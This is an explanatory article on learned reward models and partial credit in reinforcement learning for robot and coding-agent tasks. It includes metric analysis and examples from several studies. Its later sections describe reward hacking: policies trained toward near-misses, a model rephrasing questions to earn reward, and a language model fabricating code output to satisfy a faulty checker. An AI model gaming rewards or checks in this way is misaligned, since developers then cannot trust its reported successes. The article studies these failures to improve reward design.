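# Learned rewards for tasks that either pass or fail

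## What is a pass-or-fail task, and why learn a reward for it?

A pass-or-fail task is either completed or not, such as putting a plug in its socket or fixing a software bug. Engineers often train robots and coding agents for such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries the task many times, receives a numerical reward for its attempts, and shifts towards whatever earned more. The obvious choice is a binary reward, which is 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else. Developers often use a learned reward model instead, which is a second model trained to score attempts. These models usually give partial credit, a reward strictly between those for clear failure and success, so a failed attempt can still earn some reward.

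### Two tasks and their true checks

Kim, Jayaraman and Posa (2026), in *On the Utility of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Policy Learning*, simulate a robot arm that has to push a square peg into a hole. The peg is 10.5 cm long and between 1.5 and 3 cm thick. An attempt succeeds if at least 5.25 cm of the peg is in the hole within 25.86 seconds, which is 1.2 times the length of the slowest human demonstration. The simulator holds the exact position of every object, so a few lines of code can apply this success rule. The rule is the task's true check, meaning the procedure that decides whether an attempt completed the task.

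On a physical robot, those coordinates aren't automatically available. In the real insertion tasks in *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a human operator watches and decides whether the robot has succeeded. A plug must be "fully seated" in its socket. A computer memory module must be all the way into its slot, but the clips that hold it there need not engage. People choose what counts as success, and their criteria differ between projects. *InsertAnything* (2026) requires the object to reach a prescribed depth and also be properly aligned.

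The software example comes from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from open-source projects such as the web framework Django. A coding agent, which is a language model that can run commands, reads the issue, explores the code and submits a patch. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the patch is evaluated. An evaluation service applies it to a snapshot of the project, then adds and runs tests that the project's developers wrote and the agent has not seen. Some are fail-to-pass tests, which fail before the change and must pass after it. The rest already passed before the change and must still pass. If any test fails, the attempt fails, so a partial fix scores the same as no patch.

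The verdict is called "true" because it is the one that counts, but it can be wrong. In one issue that Jiang and colleagues examine, Django needed to pass on certain command-line options when it restarted itself. The model's patch supplied each option as two items, a flag and a value, where the developers had joined them into one. Python accepts either form, but the test compares the list literally, so the patch failed even though the agent's own test script had passed.

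### Learning from groups of attempts

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the system in training is the policy. It maps what it observes to what it does next, whether that is a movement of the arm or a line of code. An attempt is one complete run of the policy at a task; papers also call it a rollout or a trajectory. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, state the aim in the standard way: find the policy with the highest expected total reward,

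$$V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \geq 0} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the only reward is a 1 at the end of a successful attempt, and one ignores the discount, this total is simply the probability of success. With any other reward it is something else. The task enters the formula only through $r_t$.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train language models, including coding agents. The policy attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a reward. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes the choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the choices in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If $k$ of $R$ attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of $1 - k/R$ and each failure has an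 advantage of $-k/R$ (*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, 2026). For example, if one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds, it gets 15/16 and each failure gets −1/16.

If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem in detail.

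How often does it happen? Suppose a policy succeeds 2% of the time and its attempts are independent. Each attempt fails with probability 0.98, so all 16 fail with probability

$$0.98^{16} \approx 0.72.$$

At a success rate of 2%, about 72% of groups contain no success, so the computation spent on them is wasted. Another 24% contain exactly one. At a success rate of 0.1%, about 98% of groups would contain no success. In general, a group of $G$ attempts has identical binary rewards with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the success rate. The first term is the probability that every attempt succeeds. It is negligible at a success rate of 2%, but because of it, a policy that succeeds 98% of the time wastes just as many groups as one that succeeds 2% of the time.

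Real training sets waste a larger share of their groups than this, because their tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the 2% is an average over ten tasks, and the policy solves one of them 20% of the time and the other nine never. The nine never produce a signal, and the tenth fails to produce one in about 3% of its groups. The wasted share is then 90%, compared with 72% if every task had a 2% success rate. The formula is convex in $p$, so a spread of success rates always raises the average wasted share above its value at the mean success rate.

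Developers can also address this problem without a learned reward, by using larger groups or by sampling until a group contains both outcomes. *Gradient Starvation* (Nie and colleagues) replaces the group average with a fixed reference, so that a success always counts +1 and a failure always −1. A group of all failures then produces an update, but that update only discourages everything the policy tried. On real robots, developers often rely on human help. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) uses an algorithm that does not rely on group comparisons. The algorithm receives 20 demonstrations of each task, and a human operator steps in when the policy goes wrong.

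### Why the true check is not enough

Sometimes the true check is not available where training takes place. A simulator can report how deep the peg is, but a real robot usually has only its cameras. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that the variables that matter in a physical scene are usually noisy, incomplete or unavailable. Johannsmeier and Narang therefore train a small image classifier for each insertion task before the policy starts to learn. The classifier scores wrist-camera images from 0 to 1, and the policy receives a reward of 1 when the score exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. The same problem arises in software when a project has no tests that cover the issue.

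An engineer could write a reward by hand instead. *ConCent* (2026) describes one for insertion that has separate terms for horizontal alignment and depth, plus a bonus of 50 for success. For every new task, the engineer must supply the position of the hole, the height at which the part is fully seated, the size of each term and the threshold for success. The formula also needs the part's position at every step, which a camera does not directly provide.

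In other cases the check exists but is too expensive or laborious. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) notes that a single robot-learning experiment can produce hundreds or thousands of attempts, and that having a person review them all is expensive. Recent systems increasingly give the recording and the instruction to a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) and use its answer as though it were ground truth. Running tests on code requires good tests and a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the project's code can run. The reward model in *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) needs neither, because it scores a coding agent's attempt by reading the record of it, without running anything.

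Even when the check is available and easy to run, the policy may almost never pass it, as in the arithmetic above. A verdict of "fail" does not separate a better failed attempt from a worse one. Zhang and colleagues note that a verdict at the end also does not show which actions moved the task forward and which undid earlier work.

These difficulties call for different remedies. When the check is missing or takes too many resources to run, the ideal substitute is a perfect imitation of it. A perfect imitation doesn't help when successes are rare, because it would return the same sixteen zeros for a group of failed attempts. For the reward itself to show which way to update the model, it has to give partial credit, so that some failures score higher than others.

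### Success detectors and progress scores

A success detector outputs either a yes-or-no verdict on whether an attempt completed the task or the probability that it did. A progress score estimates how far the attempt has advanced towards completion. The two are easy to confuse because both are often numbers between 0 and 1, but a detector's 0.8 should mean that the task is probably done, while a progress score of 0.8 should mean that it is not done yet.

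Progress is harder to estimate. Zhang and colleagues stress that it depends on the task and on what has already happened, so the same image can correspond to different amounts of progress. In *Event2Reward*, Nie and colleagues give the example of a robot that drops a cup while moving it from a table to a shelf. It is hard to say how much of the robot's progress is left, though it is clearly less than a moment before. Their model estimates progress throughout the attempt, and the policy is rewarded for changes in that estimate as well as for finishing. Lee and colleagues instead score the whole attempt once, at its end, from 1 to 5. A 5 means that the final state meets every requirement. A 4 means that it is right in region and intent but misses one minor requirement, which is a failure in a pass-or-fail task.

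The two types of score overlap in practice. Shum and colleagues train their model only on resolved and unresolved attempts, with "yes" and "no" as the two possible answers. Its score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no", which can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If training uses that score directly as the reward, a broken patch that looks fairly convincing gets a fair amount of partial credit. That credit reflects the model's doubt about the outcome, not how much work remains.

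### Two kinds of near-miss

A near-miss is a failed attempt that resembles a success. Navasardyan and colleagues mention a peg that halts just before insertion and a part released slightly too early, both of which occur in ordinary robot operation. Kim and colleagues' rule counts a peg 5.25 cm deep as a success but one 5.2 cm deep as a failure. A camera may not be able to tell a near-miss from a success, because the relevant surfaces are out of view during insertion. *Facet-0* (2026) describes slightly misseated parts that look identical to properly seated ones because the gripper blocks the view. A force sensor at the wrist can distinguish the two cases, because the force rises while the part stops moving.

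*SWE-Next* (2026) reports a similar case in code. An agent found the right file for an issue in a project called Taurus, changed the relevant logic and wrote a script to reproduce the problem. Its patch satisfied five of the expected tests but not the other four.

In other near-misses, the robot performs the right action on the wrong object. In one task from *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a robot must open the middle of several drawers by at least 54 mm. *CriticHack* counts a wrong-object failure if the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out and the requested task fails. In the other task, the robot must stack a bright red cube on a block, and the error is to stack a decoy, which may be nearly the same red. *Robometer* (2026) uses the term "semantic failures" for physically plausible behaviour that violates the instruction.

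There is a looser analogy in software. Jiang and colleagues discuss an issue about the ROC curve, a standard plot of a classifier's hits against its false alarms. The person who reported it suggested capping certain thresholds at 1, and the model's patch did that. The edit was plausible and in the right place, but it didn't serve the purpose that mattered, which was to make the curve always start at the origin. That requires a first threshold above every possible score, so the developers used infinity.

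A high score means something different for each of these two kinds of failure. A peg that stops just short has gone most of the way, so a progress score of 0.9 may be accurate, though using that score as a reward could still cause problems. A robot that has opened only the wrong drawer has made no progress on its instruction, so a high score is wrong. Either kind becomes a false positive when a reward model or a test suite accepts it as a success.

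Suppose a reward model gives fifteen of the sixteen failures in the earlier group 0.1 and gives the last, a near-miss, 0.8. The average is about 0.14, so the near-miss has an advantage of about 0.66 and training moves the policy towards it. This helps if success lies a little further along the same path, but it may also teach the policy to stop at the near-miss or to open the wrong drawer more reliably. Training on partial credit may produce more near-misses than a binary reward would, depending partly on how the credit enters the reward, since some forms provably leave the best policy unchanged.

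It is also hard to tell whether a learned score tracks completion. A useful score has to rank successes above failures, including near-misses. If people read it as a probability, it also has to be calibrated, so that about 80% of the attempts scored 0.8 completed the task. Testing these properties requires verdicts from the true check for at least a sample of attempts, but developers turned to a learned reward because those verdicts were missing, hard to get or almost always "fail".

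## When does partial credit change what the agent is trained to do?

Developers add partial credit to help a policy find successes sooner. Sometimes that is its only effect, but in other cases it changes which policy earns the most reward, so that a policy that never completes the task can outscore one that often does. The effect depends on what the credit measures and how developers include it in the reward.

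### Three meanings of partial credit

Researchers use "partial credit" for at least three quantities: the probability that an attempt will eventually succeed from its current state, the distance or time it has covered along a typical successful attempt, and the share of the task's requirements it has met. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count the requirements met by agents that operate everyday apps. In one of their examples, a user wants the wake-up alarm moved earlier and all other alarms turned off. An attempt that moves the alarm and turns off "Gym" but leaves "Work" on meets two requirements but fails the task.

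Progress so far can be a poor guide to the probability of success or the amount of work left. A peg that has jammed at an angle may be 90% of the way in and have almost no chance of going further. A robot about to start a task it nearly always completes has made no progress, yet its probability of success is close to 1. A patch that fails one test in nine may need one more line or a completely different design.

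Reinforcement learning averages rewards over many attempts, and only the probability of success averages to an expected success rate. For example, two attempts that each have a 50% chance of success produce one success on average. Two half-inserted pegs don't add up to one seated peg, so an average of distances isn't a success rate.

The probability of success also differs from the distance covered when an attempt ends. If time runs out with the peg 1 mm short, the distance covered is still almost 100%, but the probability that this attempt succeeds is now 0. A learned estimate might still be 0.8, but only because of the model's uncertainty about whether the attempt has already failed.

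### Potential-based shaping

Extra rewards can train the wrong behaviour even in very simple tasks. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a bicycle that has to reach a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, an engineer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back now give −1 + 3 − 1 = 1, so riding in circles forever gives more total reward than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998, when their simulated bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

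The reward in *SpeechGym* (2026), which trains voice agents, has a similar weakness. It adds 0.1 for each successful tool call and subtracts 0.1 for each failed one. The agent keeps the 0.1 even if the call was useless, so it could in principle raise its total by repeating harmless calls.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, which is a guess at how promising the state is. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an additional

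$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the same discount factor as in the total reward. A move to a more promising state usually earns something, and a move back costs something. Without discounting, a full circle earns exactly nothing.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, works out the total for an attempt that ends after $N$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

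The sum telescopes because each potential along the way is added once on arrival and subtracted once on leaving, so only the first and last potentials remain. The first is the same for every attempt from that start. If the last is zero, the extra reward shifts every attempt's total by the same constant, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change, apart from rescaling the original reward, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

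The guarantee does not require a good potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to take potentials from a vision-language model, even though those potentials may be wrong. If the model gave a high potential to opening the wrong drawer, it could slow learning but would not change which policy is best. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) explains why: for a common family of algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting the learner with $\Phi$ as its first estimate of each state's value. A bad first estimate slows learning, but experience corrects it. The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. In a pass-or-fail task, ignoring the discount, this is the highest achievable probability of success from that state.

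The $\gamma$ in the formula is easy to leave out. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) proves that rewarding the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ changes the objective, and concludes that the policy has an incentive to reach a high-progress state quickly and stay there. That is slightly too strong, since staying there adds no reward and finishing would add more, but the policy is biased towards early progress. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.99$ and that all progress comes in one jump. Reaching 0.8 after 10 steps and stopping there is worth $0.8 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 0.72$, while completing the task after 100 steps is worth $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. With the correct formula, every step spent at 0.8 gives a reward of $-0.008$, and over a long enough wait these penalties cancel the reward for getting there.

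### The potential at the end

Grześ shows that a nonzero potential at the end of an attempt can train the agent to choose a worse outcome. In his example, one end state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The shaped rewards are $100 + 10\gamma$ and $1000\gamma$, so the agent is trained to choose the state with no reward whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1. He had previously suggested removing the extra reward from the last step only, but the same distortion can then arise one step earlier. The potential itself has to be zero wherever the attempt stops, including when it runs out of time, which can happen almost anywhere.

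If an attempt's potential rises from 0 to 0.4 and then to 0.8 before time runs out, with no discounting, it earns 0.4 twice. Resetting the final potential to zero then subtracts 0.8, so the total is 0, the same as for an attempt that never moved. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) makes the general point that if only reaching the goal is rewarded and the final potential is zero, all attempts that miss the goal have the same total. True shaping therefore gives no extra reward for a near-miss.

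However, shaping cannot help GRPO learn from groups in which every attempt fails, because those attempts would all have the same total reward. It can still help algorithms that give credit to individual steps. For failed attempts to have different totals, some credit has to remain at the end, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

A score given once, at the end of the attempt, is the extreme case. It works like the leftover term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ alone, with nothing subtracted to offset it. The theorem doesn't cover such a score, although people often call it "shaping".

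### How a near-miss can win

Suppose the whole reward is a learned score from 0 to 1, paid at the end. Policy A always ends in a near-miss that scores 0.8. Policy B succeeds half the time and scores 1, and its failures score 0.2. B's average is

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6,$$

so training favours A, which never completes the task. A binary reward would have given A 0 and B 0.5. The score is not wrong about any individual comparison, since every success scores higher than every failure. The trouble comes from averaging. B's ordinary failures are cheap under a binary reward, because all failures get 0, but here each one costs 0.6 compared with A's near-miss.

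B could overtake A by becoming more reliable, but it would have to succeed more than 75% of the time. Training may have largely abandoned B's approach by then. (With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, training reweights the two approaches exponentially by average reward, so A would take over gradually.)

An obvious remedy is to add a bonus for real success, as judged by the true check. SWE-RM's training reward for coding agents also adds a learned score to a test verdict. Suppose the bonus is 1. Policy A still always fails, now with a score of 0.9. Policy B succeeds 40% of the time, with a score of 0.9 before the bonus, and otherwise fails with a score of 0.2. B's average is

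$$0.4 \times (0.9 + 1) + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.88,$$

so A still wins, with 0.9. B's mean score without the bonus is 0.48. A bonus of $b$ adds $0.4b$ to this, so B wins only if $b$ exceeds $(0.9 - 0.48)/0.4 = 1.05$. In general, when A never succeeds, the bonus must satisfy

$$b > \frac{\text{A's score} - \text{B's mean score}}{\text{B's success rate}}.$$

The required bonus rises steeply as successes become rarer, because the success rate is in the denominator. With the same scores for successes and failures, B needs a bonus above 2.8 if it succeeds 20% of the time, above 13 at 5%, and above about 69 at 1%. A fixed bonus therefore protects least when successes are rare, which is mainly when developers turn to partial credit.

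### Leaving credit at the end on purpose

Some developers accept a changed objective in exchange for a learning signal. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on web agents, says that exact potentials are rarely available, so many methods give up the guarantee to make learning easier.

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, are explicit about it. They train coding agents on long tasks, such as rebuilding a clean database from six months of messy retail records. Their software generates each task from a hidden correct solution, so it can also check intermediate states. It gives each stage of the work a weight and caps the credit for a stage at the lowest score among the stages it depends on. The reward for an attempt is

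$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{pass}] + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T),$$

where the first term is 1 if the attempt passes and 0 otherwise, and $\Phi(s_T)$ is the final progress. In one group of eight attempts, all eight failed. Two submitted an incomplete database, five ran out of context (the amount of text the model can handle), and one built a complete database but never submitted it. With progress included, their rewards differed.

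Any pass earns 1.25 and no failure earns more than 0.25, so no single failure can beat a success. But a policy that never passes can still earn more on average than one that sometimes does, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. A policy that never passes earns at most 0.25, and one that passes with probability $p$ earns at least $1.25p$, so the second is guaranteed to earn more only when $p$ is above 20%. If the failures score 0.9 for policy A, which never passes, and 0.2 for policy B, as in the earlier example, B needs to pass about 15% of the time to match A. Hu and colleagues put the pass rate of untrained open models on such tasks at roughly one in ten or lower, so early training could favor the policy that never passes.

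The small weight of 0.25 does little to limit the effect of partial credit when every attempt in a group fails. The rewards in such a group are just $0.25\,\Phi$. Like many versions of GRPO, theirs divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Each reward's difference from the group mean and the standard deviation both contain the factor 0.25, so it cancels. A weight of 0.01 would produce practically the same advantages, so the policy would move about as strongly towards the best near-miss.

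Ma and colleagues use nearly the same total, with a weight of 0.5 and the share of checks passed as the measure of progress. They state that partial credit doesn't change the best policies as long as the task is solvable. This is compatible with Hu and colleagues' account. A policy that always succeeds gets the highest possible total, so it remains the best under either reward. But partial credit does change the ranking of policies that sometimes fail, which include nearly every policy in training.

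Ma and colleagues also tested how much the final progress helps. They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on AppWorld, a set of multi-app tasks, with three independent runs per method. One version of GRPO used only the outcome as the reward, and another added final progress to it. ProCredit used the same total reward as the second version, but also gave each turn credit for the progress it made, so turning off an alarm earned more than reading the list of alarms. The table gives the mean completion rates on the standard test set.

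| Model size | Outcome only | Outcome plus final progress | ProCredit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4B | 66.3% | 65.4% | 71.5% |
| 9B | 72.8% | 74.8% | 78.2% |
| 35B | 75.0% | 76.4% | 78.7% |

Adding the final progress made little difference compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of up to about 4 points. Most of the gain came from crediting progress to the turn that made it. This suggests that the credit left at the end, which is the distorting part of the reward, may not be the part that helps most. However, this evidence comes from one method in one main environment. The policies there also succeeded some of the time already, so groups in which every attempt failed were probably less of a problem than in Hu and colleagues' tasks.

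### Progress as a change in the probability of success

Credit at the end does no harm if it equals success itself. That is the case when $\Phi$ is the true probability of success, because after the last step this is 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, built a reward on this idea for language models that solve mathematics problems step by step. They define the progress made by a step $a$ from state $s$ as

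$$A^\mu(s, a) = Q^\mu(s, a) - V^\mu(s).$$

Here $V^\mu(s)$ is the probability that another policy $\mu$, called the prover, would reach the right answer from $s$, and $Q^\mu(s,a)$ is that probability after step $a$. A step that raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.5 gets a reward of 0.2. Over a whole solution, these changes telescope to the outcome (0 or 1) minus the starting probability, so all failed solutions to the same problem get the same total reward.

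In training, Setlur and colleagues credit each step with the expected outcome plus a multiple of its own progress. They leave out the progress of later steps, so the progress terms don't cancel exactly and the choice of prover matters. If the prover is the policy itself, the update is the same as with the outcome alone, because standard training already compares steps in this way. A prover that is too weak fails from everywhere, and one that is too strong succeeds from everywhere, so in both cases no step appears to make progress.

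Setlur and colleagues often used a "best-of-$K$" prover, which makes $K$ tries and keeps the best. If one try succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. If one step leaves the policy with a 10% chance of success and another leaves it with 30%, a best-of-4 prover's chances are 34% and 76%, so the gap doubles from 20 to about 42 points. A best-of-32 prover's chances are 97% and almost 100%, so the gap shrinks to about 3 points. In their search experiments, best-of-4 worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32.

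They also show why rewarding the change in probability is better than rewarding its level. When they rewarded the level under a strong prover, the policy learned to rephrase the question and never solved it. The prover could still solve the rephrased problem, so the useless step got a high reward. Rewarding the change made two Gemma models more than 7 percentage points more accurate than using a learned outcome reward alone, and they learned about six times as efficiently. *AgentPRM* (2025) later adapted the approach to language-model agents, combining an estimate of future success ("promise") with a measure of progress between steps.

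These probabilities are hard to estimate because each one requires repeated attempts from the same point. Setlur and colleagues sampled several completions from each intermediate point of a solution, which is easy with text. An engineer can't return a half-inserted peg to exactly the same position a hundred times to see how often the robot finishes. Distance and elapsed time are easier to label, which helps explain why developers use them even though neither is a probability.

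### Random and systematic errors

A success detector avoids the units problem, since it aims only to decide whether the task was completed. But detectors make mistakes. Let the true positive rate (TPR) be the share of successes that a detector accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) the share of failures that it accepts. If a policy succeeds with probability $q$, and errors don't depend on how it behaves, its expected reward is

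$$\text{TPR}\cdot q + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-q) = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,q.$$

This is linear in $q$, so as long as TPR exceeds FPR, a policy that succeeds more often earns more reward, however inaccurate the detector is otherwise.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) extend this argument to GRPO. In their model, the average advantage of correct answers over incorrect ones is $(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If TPR is higher than FPR, the share of incorrect answers shrinks towards zero, and noise mainly slows this. If TPR is lower, incorrect answers take over. When they randomly corrupted the rewards of a small model learning to write Python, the switch occurred where TPR equals FPR, as predicted. The theory assumes that the policy sometimes succeeds at the start of training.

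Checker errors do more harm in real training runs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers. In one study, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions only lowered a Qwen model's final accuracy from about 76% to 72%, but a Llama model collapsed at 30%, although TPR − FPR was still 0.4. Errors that would otherwise only delay learning can also cause a permanent loss of performance if the training budget is limited or the model is penalized for drifting from its starting policy.

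Near-misses break the assumption behind the formula because they make the chance of a false positive depend on what the policy does. For example, a detector might accept 90% of successes, 5% of ordinary failures and 70% of near-misses. If one failure in ten in the test data is a near-miss, the measured FPR is 11.5%, which looks acceptable next to a TPR of 90%. But a policy that always produces near-misses earns an average reward of 0.70, while one that succeeds half the time and otherwise fails in ordinary ways earns only $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.475$. As training shifts the policy towards near-misses, the FPR on its own attempts rises from 11.5% towards 70%.

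Gupta and Joshi found no equivalent of Rad and colleagues' theory for errors that a policy can learn to exploit, so the evidence is experimental. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With the true check, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. In one experiment, the checker also accepted near-misses, wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. Within about 50 training steps, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy gave. Almost every attempt then got the same reward, and accuracy stopped improving well below the level reached with the true check.

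Accepting wrong answers on only one side of the right answer, which halved the range of accepted wrong answers, made the result worse. This checker made fewer errors at the start, but it steadily pushed the policy towards guessing too high or too low.

Egashira and colleagues also tested checkers that accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly kept reasoning correctly and put the word at the start, and accuracy levelled off. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and make up the output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The outcome depended on whether the rewarded behaviour tended to accompany correct answers. By analogy, a detector that accepts pegs just short of the required depth might stall a robot's progress, while one that accepts the wrong drawer could train the robot to stop opening the right one. This analogy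 is speculative, since Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of this kind even for language-model agents.

When Egashira and colleagues used the true check on one training step in ten, the policies that had levelled off recovered most of the lost accuracy. Preventing the collapse required using the true check on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the behaviour that exploited the faulty checker and learned to combine it with correct answers.

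## How is a score compared with actual completion?

Developers can compare a reward model's scores with actual pass-or-fail results in several ways, and the same model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Right and wrong verdicts

Suppose a success detector judges 200 attempts, of which 40 completed the task and 160 failed. It accepts 36 of the successes and 16 of the failures. Its true positive rate (TPR) is 36/40 = 90%, and its false positive rate (FPR) is 16/160 = 10%.

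Plain accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here (36 + 144)/200 = 90%. That sounds good, but a detector that rejected everything would be right about all 160 failures and reach 80%. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{TPR} + (1 - \text{FPR})}{2}.$$

Balanced accuracy is 0.90 for the detector in the example and 0.50 for one that rejects everything, accepts everything or guesses at random. Navasardyan and colleagues use it in FailBench because the share of successes varies across their data sets. Balanced accuracy is above 0.5 exactly when TPR exceeds FPR, which is also the condition for a detector with random errors to reward a better policy more.

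Balanced accuracy treats missed successes and accepted failures as interchangeable. A detector with a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 20% scores 0.90, and so does one with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 0%. Developers who want to select successful attempts for a policy to imitate would much prefer the second, which never accepts a failure.

The relevant measure for that purpose is precision, the share of accepted attempts that completed the task. In the example it is 36/52, or 69%. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) tested a detector with a precision of only 33% on simulated two-armed robot tasks. Training a policy on the attempts the detector accepted often made the policy worse, probably because so many of them were failures.

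### The effect of the success rate

Precision depends on the policy as well as on the detector. If the policy succeeds with probability $q$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot q}{\text{TPR}\cdot q + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-q)}.$$

If a policy succeeds 5% of the time, 1,000 attempts include 50 successes and 950 failures. The same detector, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, accepts 45 of the successes and 95 of the failures, so only 45 of the 140 accepted attempts, about 32%, are real successes. If the policy succeeded half the time, 90% of the accepted attempts would be real successes. To reach 90% precision at a success rate of 5%, the detector would need an FPR of about 0.5%.

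A detector's precision can be much lower at the start of training, when the policy rarely succeeds, than on a balanced test set. Ma, Hejna and colleagues built a detector whose precision and true positive rate were both 71% on policies that succeeded about half the time, which implies a false positive rate of about 29%. With the same error rates and a success rate of 5%, its precision would be about 11%.

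A detector with low precision can still be useful as a reward. Even at 32% precision, accepted attempts are over six times as likely to be successes as attempts in general. But most rewarded attempts are failures, so the kind of failure matters a great deal.

### Ranking successes above failures

AUROC, unlike TPR, FPR and precision, does not require a threshold for acceptance. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three successes score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four failures score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the 12 success-failure pairs, the success scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

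How a metric treats ties can matter for models that use only a few score levels. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of robot reward models, uses a metric similar to AUROC that gives no credit for ties. A model that gives every attempt the same score gets 0, instead of the 0.5 it would get with AUROC. This is probably one reason the RoboReward models, which score from 1 to 5, get only about 0.3 on the benchmark's metric.

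The result also depends on which attempts are compared. For example, a policy might complete an easy task 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, while a reward model gives every attempt at the easy task 0.8 and every attempt at the hard task 0.2. With equally many attempts at each, the pooled AUROC is 0.90, but within each task it is 0.5 because all the scores are the same. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so a policy trained with it would learn nothing from these scores. Liu and colleagues compare only attempts at the same task. Shum and colleagues compute one AUROC for 16,000 attempts at 500 software issues, so part of their figure may come from recognising which issues are easy.

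### How a pooled figure hides near-misses

Luo and colleagues (*CriticHack*) show that AUROC splits exactly by type of failure. If $\lambda$ is the share of failures that are near-misses, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{all}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{near-miss}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

The reason is simple: a randomly chosen failure is a near-miss with probability $\lambda$. Suppose near-misses make up a quarter of failures. A model cannot tell them from successes at all (0.50), but it is very good at recognising ordinary failures (0.95). Its overall AUROC is

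$$0.25 \times 0.50 + 0.75 \times 0.95 \approx 0.84,$$

which most people would consider decent. Adding more obvious failures to the test set would improve it further. If only 5% of failures were near-misses, the same model would get 0.93.

In Luo and colleagues' drawer task, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 against all of the initial policy's failures but only 0.539 against those in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. Wrong-drawer attempts made up about 17% of the failures, so they had little effect on the overall AUROC.

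The weights also change during training. If near-misses grow from a quarter of failures to three quarters, the AUROC in the example falls from 0.84 to 0.61, even though the reward model hasn't changed. An average over several data sets also depends on how they are weighted. In FailBench, Gemini 3 Flash scores higher than Gemma-4-31B (0.77 to 0.75) when every data set has equal weight, but lower (0.74 to 0.76) when every attempt has equal weight.

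### Calibration

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by ten would leave it unchanged, so a high AUROC does not mean that a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of completion. To test whether it does, researchers group attempts into bins with similar scores and compare each bin's average score with the share of its attempts that completed the task. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average score, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal.

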